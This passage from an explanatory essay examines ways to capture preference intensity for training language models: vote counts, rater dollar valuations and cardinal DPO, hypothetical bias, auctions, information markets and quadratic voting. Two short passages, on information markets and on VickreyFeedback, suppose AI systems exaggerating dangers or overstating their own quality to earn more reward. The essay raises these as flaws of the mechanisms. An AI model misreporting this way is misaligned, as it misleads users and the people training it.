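Vote counts can also replace the all-or-nothing label. Vote-based preference optimization (VPO), a method from 2024, uses the votes on each side to estimate the probability that one response is better, then trains the system towards that probability. The estimate starts from a prior belief, so a few votes can't push it to 0% or 100%. A prior that treats every probability as equally likely has the same effect as adding one vote to each side.

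A 4–0 vote then becomes 5 to 1, or 83%, and the target for the reward gap is 1.61. A 3–1 vote becomes 4 to 2, with a target of 0.69. A single label for one response becomes 2 to 1, which also gives 0.69. This fixes one problem with single labels, since the loss no longer keeps falling as the gap widens. But the target now depends partly on how many people voted. A 40–0 vote has a target of 3.71, more than twice that of a 4–0 vote, even if both groups of voters cared equally little.

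A rater can't exaggerate her preference in a vote count because she has one vote on each pair. She also can't save her vote on a pair she hardly cares about and use it on one that matters more to her.

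## Asking raters what an improvement is worth in money

A developer who trains on grades such as "much better" has to assign a number to each grade, but a dollar amount is already a number. If a rater would pay $5 to get the right dosage and 5 cents to get the right spelling, she has set the ratio between the two improvements at 100 to 1 herself.

Whitfill and Slocum collected monetary valuations for a public dataset called CardinalPrefs. Five raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers who had labelled data for language models before, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena. For each pair, a rater put the better response on top and typed her willingness to pay, the most she would spend to get it instead of the worse one.

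The raters reported that typing an amount made each pair take roughly 6–10% longer. This is only their impression, but even twice that would be little extra work compared with collecting the 1,100 or so labels a developer would need to measure a single 90% choice frequency.

The amounts look sensible in clear cases. For one pair, a rater typed 6.34 to get a full list of common data structures instead of a response containing only a spreadsheet error code. For another, the amount was 0.13 for a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". A graded scale would also have separated these two pairs. Whether the amounts are accurate enough to settle trade-offs is a harder test.

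### Fitting reward gaps to dollar amounts

Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error:

loss = (r_preferred − r_other − w)²

Here w is the amount the rater typed. The loss is zero when the reward gap equals w, and training shrinks the gap if it exceeds w. Training with a margin instead keeps pushing the gap wider, though more and more weakly.

If a rater puts $5 on the dosage and 5 cents on the spelling, her dosage label pushes the scores apart 100 times as hard as her spelling label when all the scores are equal. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, both labels would push with a strength of 0.5. The spelling gap settles at 0.05 even if every rater chooses the correct spelling, so unanimous agreement no longer produces the score gap of a strong preference.

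If three raters value the same improvement at $2, $3 and $10, the best-fitting gap is their average, $5. The average takes into account the size of every amount, but one exaggerated or mistyped amount can distort it, as in the earlier example with ratings from 0 to 10.

The same change works for DPO. In cardinal DPO (CDPO), the reward gap measures how far the system has shifted towards the preferred response since training began, and the loss pulls this gap towards w. Whitfill and Slocum used CDPO in their experiments because it needs less computing than RLHF.

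The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so every dollar is worth the same to a rater however many she has already spent. This is reasonable for small sums, since spending 50 cents barely changes anyone's wealth, but less so for large sums or long lists. If five raters split 25,000 pairs evenly, each judges 5,000, and a rater who offers $2 for every pair has offered $10,000 in total, which may be more than she has.

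Because a dollar means less to a richer rater, Whitfill and Slocum divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all the scores by one constant doesn't change which model is best. But they used a different constant for each rater, which the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose one rater sees only medical questions and types $10 and $30, while another sees only poems and types $0.10 and $0.30. Dividing turns both sets of amounts into 1 and 3, so the medical answers count no more than the poems. Using separate constants does little harm if every rater gets a similar mix of prompts.

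The division also gives developers some of the protection against exaggeration that a budget would, as does ranking each annotator's grades separately. A rater who doubles all her amounts gains no influence, and one who inflates a single amount reduces the weight of her others.

For some pairs, raters didn't give values in dollars but took a reference improvement as worth 1 and valued other improvements relative to it. Raters who do this directly give the exchange rate between improvements that a developer needs, and their answers don't depend on their income. Whitfill and Slocum combined both kinds of label to get a larger dataset, so their results don't show which works better.

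### Three experiments

The first experiment simplified the choice between models so that a person could judge it. Two systems gave the same answers except on three prompts. For each of the three, raters chose the better response and stated how much money the improvement was worth, then said which system they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO could each adjust only the mix of the two systems, and a mix counted as correct if it gave more weight to the system the rater preferred. DPO in effect favours whichever system wins most of the three prompts, while under CDPO one large amount can outweigh two small ones.

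Across 401 cases, CDPO chose correctly 90.27% of the time and DPO 83.29%. They made different choices in only 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. The shares add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when the rater was indifferent, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times.

This is the best evidence for the method, because the raters' choices between whole systems show directly how they resolve a trade-off. The lead of 7 percentage points is nearly five times its standard error. But the same people had just typed the amounts and could have added them up before choosing, so the test partly measures their consistency. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, so the lead may be larger than a repeat would find. Plain comparisons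 also did fairly well, matching the raters' preferred system five times in six.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the raters. For each pair of responses in a version of UltraFeedback, CDPO received the exact difference between the reward model's two scores, and DPO received only which score was higher. Each method trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the reward model then scored the new responses. With the starting model's score set to zero, CDPO's average was 50% higher than DPO's. CDPO did about as well as DPO on pairs with small differences and better on pairs with large ones.

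CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that dollar amounts would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and only if the labels have no errors. CDPO was also trained on the same numbers that were later used to judge the result. Accurate sizes for improvements are clearly useful, but a simulation can't establish that people can supply them.

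The third experiment used the real amounts from CardinalPrefs. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each system favoured the rater's preferred response in pairs left out of training. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the rater's amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
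| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction. CDPO got more of the valuable pairs right but lost some accuracy on style, and it didn't get more pairs right overall. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two systems scored within half a point of each other, as expected if the amounts changed CDPO's priorities but not its abilities.

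The results are still weak. Both systems favoured the preferred response only slightly more often than chance, although the raters agreed on about 67% of a small shared set. The two style figures are consistent with 6 and 5 correct out of 9, or 12 and 10 out of 18, so they may depend on very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, CDPO won about 55% more often than DPO, which amounts to only two more wins per hundred answers.

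The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely training holds the system to its starting point. With a weaker hold, CDPO favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. With a stronger one, both scored 34.0%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Whitfill and Slocum call the findings robust because CDPO never did worse than DPO on these measures, but a lead that varies between 0 and 15 points is hard to rely on, especially without standard errors. They consider such scores unsuited to significance testing, though a standard error for a share of correct answers is easy to calculate.

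### Comparing errors on different scales

Whitfill and Slocum also compared the systems' reward gaps with the amounts raters typed for pairs outside the training set. CDPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower than DPO's. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry model captures intensity poorly, but the comparison favours CDPO.

Squared error penalizes a model for using the wrong unit, even if its proportions are right. Suppose the amounts for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3, and one model gives gaps of 2, 4 and 6. These gaps are exactly proportional to the amounts, but their mean squared error is 4.67. A model that gives every pair a gap of 2 has an error of only 0.67, even though its gaps don't reflect any differences in intensity. CDPO learns its unit from the amounts, while DPO's unit comes from the logistic curve.

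Before training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley-Terry scores. This removes only the crudest mismatch in scale. Suppose DPO's gaps have the same spread as the amounts and a correlation of 0.3 with them. Multiplying every gap by 0.3 would then reduce the squared error by 35% without adding any information about which preferences are stronger.

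A fairer test would first multiply DPO's gaps by the single factor that fits best, or would report correlations, as Kaufmann and colleagues did for response times. CDPO would probably still do better. If the spreads are equal and the correlation is not negative, rescaling can remove at most half of the error. But CDPO's real advantage is probably much smaller than 55.92%.

A second argument against the Bradley-Terry model is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum plotted all the amounts and found a more peaked distribution than the logistic one they think the model implies. But the model's logistic curve describes the random errors in a choice between two particular responses. It does not restrict how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

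### Amounts that nobody pays

Unlike shoppers, the CardinalPrefs raters apparently had no limited budget, so they could have typed $5 for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum describe amounts "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts" in the caption to their first figure, but in their conclusion they list a fixed budget as future work, and their account of the instructions doesn't include one.

The raters didn't pay the amounts they named either. The only money that depended on their labels was a bonus for accuracy, which Whitfill and Slocum measured by agreement with other raters' labels. The bonus gave raters a reason to be careful, but it also encouraged them to guess what others would choose and gave them no reason to report how much they themselves cared.

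Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum defend unpaid answers by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, which covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, people stated 1.35 times what they paid, which supports the defence. The mean ratio was 2.60, because in the ten worst cases people stated about ten times what they paid.

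If everyone overstated by the same factor, it would not matter for training. The division by each rater's standard deviation would cancel it, and the ratios between amounts would stay correct. But Murphy and colleagues found that the bias grows with the stated amount. Their simplest equation is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 · ln(stated) + 0.046 · (ln(stated))²

| Stated amount | Predicted actual payment | Stated ÷ actual |
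|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1.76 | 1.1 |
| $10 | $4.90 | 2.0 |
| $50 | $17.31 | 2.9 |

According to this equation, a rater who states $50 for one improvement and $2 for another would actually pay about ten times as much for the first, although the stated amounts differ by a factor of 25. Murphy and colleagues also write that a stated $10 needs essentially no correction, but their equation gives a correction factor of 2 for that amount. They fitted the equation to averages from studies of many different goods, so it may not describe how one person's answers vary. Still, it suggests that raters' stated amounts could overstate the largest gaps relative to the smallest, whereas the Bradley-Terry model tends to compress them.

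Later estimates of the average bias vary. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 comparisons for private goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, found that stated amounts were about twice the actual ones. The largest of these reviews, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), covers 131 studies. Ohio State University publicized it under the title *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018).

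The size of the overstatement seems to depend on the kind of good. Schmidt and Bijmolt predict that people asked directly for an amount overstate what they would pay by 9% for everyday goods and by 28% for specialty goods, which take buyers more effort to assess. A better answer from an AI system is probably closer to a specialty good, since hardly anyone has ever bought a single answer. Murphy and colleagues also found weak evidence that the bias is larger for public goods, and an improvement to a shared model is a public good.

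The reviews disagree on other points. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named an amount, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias when researchers inferred amounts from choices between products. Murphy and colleagues also found that students overstated more than other adults, possibly because the students were tested in groups, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found that students overstated less. A developer therefore can't simply apply a correction factor from this literature to a mixed group of undergraduates and freelancers.

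Some inexpensive remedies seem to help. Researchers can warn people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, ask them afterwards how sure they are that they would pay, or convince them that their answers will affect a real decision, which economists call consequentiality. Penn and Hu found that all three reduce the bias. In nine studies that Murphy and colleagues examined separately, various corrections lowered the median ratio of stated to actual amounts from 2.66 to 1.18. A developer could easily add a warning and a question about certainty to a labelling tool.

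### The dispute over contingent valuation

Economists have argued for decades over whether to trust stated amounts at all. In contingent valuation, researchers survey people about what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the protection of a wilderness. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012), part of an exchange in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, presented these surveys as a practical alternative when there are no prices to use. People may be willing to pay to protect a place that neither they nor perhaps anyone else will ever visit, and their purchases generally don't reveal this. Purchases generally don't reveal "nosy" preferences about the answers an AI system gives to other people either.

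In another article titled *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Hausman calls the method "hopeless". He objects to hypothetical bias and to what economists call embedding and scope problems, where people's answers barely change with the amount of a good on offer. For instance, someone might offer about as much to save one lake as to save ten. He believes that respondents often have no stable preference and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Ghafouri and colleagues raise the same suspicion about people who rate AI responses.

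Other economists did not accept this verdict. Lusk (2012), in *How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*, counted two of the three articles in the exchange as broadly favourable to the method. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, answered Hausman's claims one by one, but argued only that the debate was still open.

Problems of scope would be especially harmful in AI training, because RLHF adds up scores over many prompts. If a rater would pay $5 for one correct dosage and still only $5 for a hundred, adding up a hundred of her separate answers would give $500, which is far too much. The first CardinalPrefs experiment is a small test of this. Raters' choices between whole systems usually agreed with the sums of the amounts they gave for individual prompts, but those sums covered only three prompts.

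Hausman concludes that such surveys deserve "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems. He would leave the decision to experts or the political process. A developer could likewise ignore raters' amounts and set the weights herself, which may be the better choice for medical accuracy. But if she uses neither the amounts nor her own weights, the Bradley-Terry model will set the weights from choice frequencies, and stated amounts don't have to be very good to improve on those.

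### Making an answer binding

Researchers can give people a reason to state their true willingness to pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure as one of the two most common methods. A participant states the most she would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her amount, she must buy the product at that price. Otherwise she can't buy it.

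Suppose an improvement is worth $3 to a rater, and every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely. Her average gain depends on the amount she states.

| Amount stated | Average gain |
|---|---|
| $2 | $0.40 |
| $3 | $0.45 |
| $5 | $0.25 |
| $10 | −$2.00 |

If she states $5, she may have to pay $4 for something worth $3 to her. If she states $2, she may miss the chance to get it for $2.50. Stating $3 is her best choice because her amount decides whether she buys, not what she pays. But stating $3.50 would cost her little more than a cent on average, so the procedure discourages wild exaggeration much better than it encourages precision.

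In a Vickrey auction, other people's bids take the place of the random draw. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the improvement is worth $3 to a rater and she bids $3. If the best rival bid is $2, she wins and pays $2, just as she would if she bid $5. If the best rival bid is $4, a bid of $5 would win, but she would lose a dollar.

A developer wouldn't have to charge raters for every label. Schmidt and Bijmolt describe experiments in which participants make many choices and the researcher carries out only one, drawn at random. Participants have a reason to take every choice seriously because any of them could be the real one. A rater could state amounts for 200 pairs and pay for at most one. Her amounts would still be comparable, even without a budget to divide between the pairs, because she had weighed each improvement against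 her own money.

People also have to understand the procedure. The ratio of stated to actual amounts was about 20% higher in studies where participants had practised with mock auctions than in studies that didn't introduce the method. So the "actual" amounts that economists use as a benchmark may depend on how they explain the rules.

The larger difficulty for AI feedback is that paid annotators have no use for what they would be buying. If an annotator comparing two answers about a stranger's medicine had to spend her own money, she would honestly offer nothing for the better one, whether the difference was a typo or a fatal dose. Binding procedures measure what an improvement is worth to the person who pays, so they suit users asking their own questions, not hired raters. With the unpaid question in CardinalPrefs, a rater can at least imagine that she needs the answer.

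A binding procedure must also sometimes give the user the worse answer, since otherwise she has no reason to pay for the better one. That is acceptable if she asked for a poem, but not if she asked about a drug dosage. If she has to read both answers to value the difference, she already has the better one and gains nothing by paying.

### Paying for information

Economists call this last difficulty the buyer's inspection paradox. A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and she can't give it back once she has. A language model can help because it can read an offer, decide whether to buy it for its user, and keep no memory of what it rejected. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) builds on an earlier proposal for such a market, the Information Bazaar.

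They also study how to use such valuations as feedback. An AI system in training would offer information to a person with a decision to make, and its reward would depend on how much the information was worth to her. They define this worth as the result of her decision with the information, minus the result of the decision she would have made without it, minus the price. If a $5 answer about a tax form saves her from a $200 penalty, it is worth $195. If the answer changes nothing, it is worth −$5. The reward therefore directly reflects the intensity of her preference, without anyone having to state it on a scale.

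But inspection alone doesn't keep the seller honest. In one of their examples, a buyer initially gives an event a 10% probability. A persuasive claim raises her estimate to 40%, but further context, which the seller also knows, would lower it to 20%. Her reward is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. By her own estimate, the claim alone raises her expected reward by about 0.31, while the claim and context together raise it by only about 0.04. A seller who earns what the buyer thinks the information is worth will therefore leave out the context.

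Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy is to let other sellers offer information about the information. Before the buyer's agent accepts the claim, it can buy a correction, and before buying the correction it can buy evidence about it, down to some fixed depth. The agent must keep whatever it buys. Suppose it learns that a certain legume is toxic and, before deciding whether to buy that warning, learns that boiling removes the toxins. If it forgets about boiling when it chooses a meal, it will settle for rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier.

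They prove that an agent who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would choose this protocol over any other in which decisions depend only on purchased information. They also built a working server for such a market, but describe their mechanism for training AI systems as imperfect. The proofs assume that buyers update their beliefs flawlessly, which neither people nor language models do. A system rewarded for sales would also have a reason to learn to sell, and might exaggerate a danger to make its warning seem more valuable.

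The approach is also limited because it defines value only as information that improves a decision, so a better poem or a kinder tone would be worth nothing. These are among the qualities for which developers still depend most on preference labels.

### Auctions for labels and responses

An auction can also run in the opposite direction, with the developer as the buyer. If annotators bid for labelling work, a pharmacist might ask for $10 a label and a student for $1. These bids would show what each person's time is worth and could help the developer buy labels cheaply. They would not show how strongly either annotator prefers one response to another, because neither would be paying to get the response they prefer.

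Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, propose an auction for AI training in which the sellers are language models rather than people. Several models answer the same prompt, and each reports the quality of its own response. The developer buys the two responses with the highest reported quality, pays both sellers according to the lower of the two figures, and uses the responses as a preference pair. Zhang and Duan suggest using length as a stand-in for quality when nothing better is available, which would reward padded answers.

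The paper argues that the auction gives sellers a reason to be truthful, but the payment rule seems to undermine this. A winner's own bid can set the price, which never happens in a real Vickrey auction. If four models declare qualities of 10, 7, 5 and 4, the first two each receive 7. If the second had declared 9 instead, both would have received 9, so the second model gains by exaggerating.

Their experiment didn't test the sellers' honesty, because it used GPT-4's ratings of existing UltraFeedback responses as the declared qualities. When they trained on a quarter of the data, pairing the best response with the second best gave better results than pairing it with a random worse one. With all the data, ordinary DPO did better on these pairs when it gave more weight to those with a larger difference in quality, and the resulting system roughly matched one trained on the usual pairs. The weights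 ranged only from 1 to 1.5, so a pair with the largest difference counted at most 1.5 times as much as a tie. The weights also came from GPT-4's scores, so no human rater had to give up anything to show how strongly she preferred a response.

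## Giving raters a budget of votes, with linear or quadratic prices

A developer can give raters a budget without using money. Each rater gets a batch of comparisons and a fixed number of voice credits, say 100, and uses them to buy votes for the response she prefers in each pair. If she buys more votes for a correct dosage, she has fewer credits left for tone or spelling. RadicalxChange, which supports the idea, writes in *Quadratic Voting* that "shouting about an issue will leave one with significantly less voice" for other issues. The credits are worth nothing outside the batch, and every rater gets the same number regardless of wealth.

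Nobody seems to have published a trial of giving raters a vote budget when training a language model, so for AI feedback the idea is still only a proposal. The evidence on vote budgets comes from voting theory, elections and surveys.

### One credit per vote

Suppose a rater has 100 credits to spend on four pairs, and her preferences have intensities of 8, 4, 4 and 2. Each vote costs one credit and has the same small chance, q, of changing the result on any pair. A vote is worth 8q to her on the first pair and at most 4q on any other, so she gains at least 4q from every credit she moves to the first. She therefore puts all 100 credits there, and the developer learns nothing about how much she cares about the other three.

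When the price per vote is constant, a rater has no reason to stop buying votes, because each extra vote is worth as much to her as the last. A shopper, by contrast, stops buying books before her money runs out because each extra book is worth less to her than the one before.

Storable votes, a scheme developed by the economist Alessandra Casella, allow this outcome. Each voter has one ordinary vote on every question and some bonus votes to use on any question. Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, explain that in a large electorate, voters do best to put all their bonus votes on one question, so a single bonus vote is enough. Suppose three of seven raters want a formal tone and the other four want a casual one. If all three use their bonus vote on tone and only one of the four does, the minority wins by 6 votes to 5.

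Casella and Sanchez also give a formula for the average gain. It measures each voting method by how much it improves on deciding every question with a coin toss. With K questions and one bonus vote, storable votes multiply the improvement from majority voting by

(K · m + M) / ((K + 1) · m)

where m is the average intensity of a preference and M is the average intensity of a voter's strongest one. If there are four questions and intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, m is 0.5 and M is 0.8, so the result is 2.8 / 2.5 = 1.12, a gain of 12%. The formula assumes that voters' preferences are independent and that neither side of a question tends to have stronger feelings.

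### Charging the square of the votes

In quadratic voting, n votes on one question cost n² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second costs 3 more, and the third costs 5 more. If uₖ is the intensity of a rater's preference on pair k and vₖ is the number of votes she buys, her problem is to

maximize q(u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) subject to v₁² + v₂² + … = 100

Levin and Milgrom's method for the shopper also works here. Charging λ for each credit and setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives

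quₖ = 2λvₖ, so vₖ = (q / 2λ) · uₖ

The factor q / 2λ is the same for every pair, so her votes are proportional to her intensities. In the example, the squares of 8, 4, 4 and 2 add up to 100, so she buys 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes, which cost 64, 16, 16 and 4 credits.

At that point, adding a small fraction of a vote costs credits at a rate of 16 per vote on the first pair, 8 on each of the middle two and 4 on the last. Dividing each pair's intensity by its price gives 0.5 every time, so she gains nothing by moving credits between pairs. Unlike the shopper, she stops because each extra vote on a pair costs more than the last.

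The table shows the value of three ways to spend the 100 credits. Each figure is the sum of votes times intensity, and multiplying it by q gives her expected benefit.

| How she spends her credits | Linear price | Quadratic price |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first pair | 800 | 80 |
| Evenly | 450 | 90 |
| So that votes are proportional to intensity | 556 | 100 |

Other rising prices would also stop her from putting everything on one pair, but her votes would no longer be proportional to her intensities. If n votes cost n³ credits, the first pair would get only twice as many votes as the last, although she cares four times as much about it. If they cost n to the power 1.5, it would get 16 times as many. Lalley and Weyl (2014) explain in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost keeps votes proportional to intensity, because only its marginal price rises linearly with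 the number of votes.

The incentive to be precise is weak, though. A rater who spreads her credits evenly still gets 90% of the maximum benefit, so she may not bother to work out exactly how much she cares about each pair.

### When votes reflect intensity

The derivation assumes that an extra vote has the same chance of mattering everywhere, but Lalley and Weyl show that this isn't quite true when voters act strategically. They study a single yes-or-no decision in which people buy votes with money and know only their own preferences. If the population favours one side on average, someone with extreme views on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone.

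However, the chance that such a person exists is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of voters. Nearly everyone else buys votes almost in proportion to the intensity of their preferences, and Lalley and Weyl prove that the loss of total value approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Their proof assumes that voters' preferences are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows.

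There is less theory about credits that people spread over several questions. Casella and Sanchez knew of no full analysis of how strategic voters would behave here, and their own derivation, which Weyl suggested, assumes that every vote has the same chance of changing the outcome. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) analyse a single election with several options and fixed credits. They argue that the results for large electorates should also hold in this setting, but show that a voter can sometimes gain by giving more votes to another option than to her favourite.

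These results for large electorates apply only loosely to AI feedback, because most pairs have a single label. A reward model can combine votes from similar pairs, but the theory doesn't cover this. A strategic rater may also save her credits for questions on which other raters disagree, as she could when comparing preferences.

### Trials in elections and surveys

People seem able to use such budgets sensibly without the theory. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* found that laboratory participants cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, though not in the numbers that are optimal in theory. The outcomes were still nearly as efficient as the theory predicts.

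Casella and Sanchez then tested both schemes on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four proposals for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public bonds. Participants first said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each was to them. About half then received a single bonus vote.

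The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes weighted 1 each, three weighted 1.2, two weighted 1.5, or one weighted 2, with each vote on a different proposal. Casting fewer votes therefore reduced their total weight, from 4 with four votes to 2 with one. To give participants a stake, the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any proposal that passed.

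Of the people given a bonus vote, 74% put it on the proposal they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, although only 24% should have, judging by their own points. Both schemes produced the same four results as majority voting. To see what could happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group's answers. They measured welfare by the points on the winning side, scaled so that random decisions scored 0% and the best possible decisions scored 100%.

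| Average over the simulations | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible welfare gain, majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible welfare gain, tested scheme | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority win in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

Both schemes raised welfare on average, but the gains were not statistically significant. Majority voting had also worked so well in the quadratic group that there was little left to gain. When a minority won under quadratic voting, welfare fell almost a third of the time. Participants also had no incentive to divide their 100 points honestly, which weakens the welfare measure.

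Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives also used quadratic voting in April 2019 to choose priorities from 107 bills. Each lawmaker had 100 credits, and none spent them all on one bill. A bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. The lawmakers had a stake in the outcome, but they didn't try another method for comparison.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) reports the best comparison with rating scales, a randomized experiment run in October 2018 with 3,551 people from a representative US panel. One group marked how strongly they favoured or opposed ten policies on a Likert scale, the usual survey scale with grades such as "a little" and "a great deal". A second group also said how important each issue was to them personally. The third had 100 credits to spend on the ten policies at quadratic prices.

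The researchers then tested how well the answers predicted what people did. Participants could donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered the survey again. They could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reward or punish another participant for earlier donations.

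Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than the Likert scale did. On the later tasks, the estimated effects with quadratic votes were at least twice as large as with the Likert scale, though less certain. Adding the importance question increased the Likert scale's effects by half at most, and none of those increases was statistically significant. But on the later tasks, the difference between quadratic voting and the Likert scale with the importance question wasn't statistically significant either. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by asking raters one more question.

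The size of the advantage also depends on how Cavaillé and colleagues measured it. They rescaled every method's answers to run from 0 to 1, then estimated how much behaviour changed between the two ends. On the Likert scale, many answers about issues such as gun control bunched at one end, while few people who were given votes cast more than seven on any issue. If one method's answers are half as spread out, its estimated effect will be twice as large even if it correlates with behaviour no better. The researchers conclude that the noise grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed fairly stable.

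Quadratic votes did reveal differences that the Likert scale hid. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the Likert scale, so men's and women's answers differed little. Under quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Ratings used to train a reward model likewise fail to separate strong preferences from weaker ones when raters mark every correction "much better".

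Two smaller experiments also compared quadratic surveys with Likert scales. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) asked participants how much of a $35 prize they would donate to each of several charities, or towards improving different aspects of watching a video. Quadratic votes matched these donations better than Likert answers, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. The comparison with Likert scales alone can't show whether the limited budget or the quadratic price made the difference. *i can show what i really like* (2021) presents such user studies as a new application for a method that researchers had mostly used for public policy and education.

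### Turning votes into reward scores

A developer could use the votes as weights, margins or targets for the reward gap. Suppose raters put 8 votes on each of many similar dosage pairs and 2 on each of many similar spelling pairs, and mistakenly vote for the wrong answer in 1% of each kind. The table shows the reward gap each method would produce.

| Use of the votes | Dosage gap | Spelling gap | Ratio |
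|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Margins | 12.6 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Targets, with squared error | 7.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Weights let the side with more votes win when raters disagree about a pair. But the gap depends on the ratio of votes, so a pair with 10 votes to 5 gets the same gap as one with 1,000 to 500. RLHF would treat the two pairs as equally important.

The squared-error loss that Whitfill and Slocum used for dollar amounts fits quadratic voting best. It trains the reward gap between two responses to match the average number of votes per rater, counting votes for one response as positive and votes for the other as negative, so votes add up much as they do in an election. If ten raters see a pair, one more vote moves the average by 0.1, however large the gap is. With weights or margins, an extra vote has less effect once the reward model predicts the pair well. Squared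 error is therefore closer to the assumption that a vote matters equally on every pair, as long as every pair has the same number of raters.

The developer also has to train on votes, not credits. The rater in the earlier example spent 16 times as many credits on her strongest preference as on her weakest (64 versus 4), although she cares only four times as much about it. If raters learned that credits determined the result, the price would in effect be linear again, and they would have a reason to spend all their credits on one pair.

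A rater's choice to spend nothing on a pair is also useful data. If she read both responses and kept her credits for other pairs, the developer should count her vote as zero in the average. Leaving it out would make the pair look as important to all raters as it is to the few who voted on it.

### Raters with nothing at stake

Credits discourage exaggeration only if the rater cares how her votes affect the system. A paid annotator who will never use the system loses nothing if she puts ten votes on the first pair and ignores the rest.

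The trials don't answer this objection. Casella and Sanchez used donations to give people a stake. Cavaillé and colleagues' survey had no effect on policy, yet the credits still seemed to help, perhaps because having to choose made people think about their priorities. But those participants already had views on guns and abortion, whereas an annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's tax question may have no priorities for a budget to reveal.

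A budget might still help when annotators apply the developer's standards. With limited votes, a conscientious annotator can't mark every fault as urgent, so she has to decide which ones the developer would most want to fix. Ranking each annotator's ordinary grades separately would achieve something similar with less work.

Users are better candidates because they have to live with the results. A developer could give each user credits that affect only her own version of an assistant. If she spent them all on its jokes, she would have none left to correct its tax advice. Nobody else could outvote her, so she would have no reason to guess how other people would vote. But most users rarely click a heart, so it isn't clear how many would manage a budget.

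### The same preference in different batches

A rater's votes show how much she cares about a pair relative to the others in its batch. Casella and Sanchez note that the points in their survey measured each proposal's importance only relative to the other three. In AI feedback, the developer chooses the batch, and choosing a different one can change the votes even if no one's preferences change.

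Suppose a rater's preference has an intensity of 8 on one pair and 4 on another in the same batch. The table shows how many votes she would buy for each as the other two pairs change, if she could buy fractions of a vote.

| Intensities of the other two pairs | Votes on the pair with intensity 8 | Votes on the pair with intensity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 4 and 2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
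| 40 and 40 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The same preference gets more than six times as many votes in the first batch as in the last. If a batch contained only spelling mistakes, the worst one could get as many votes as a wrong dosage in a medical batch. The developer would then be unable to use the votes to compare prompts, which was the purpose of the budget.

Random batches with a mix of subjects reduce the problem, and so do larger batches, because their total intensity varies less. But if a few errors matter thousands of times as much as the rest, a batch that contains one will still have a much higher total intensity than a batch that doesn't.

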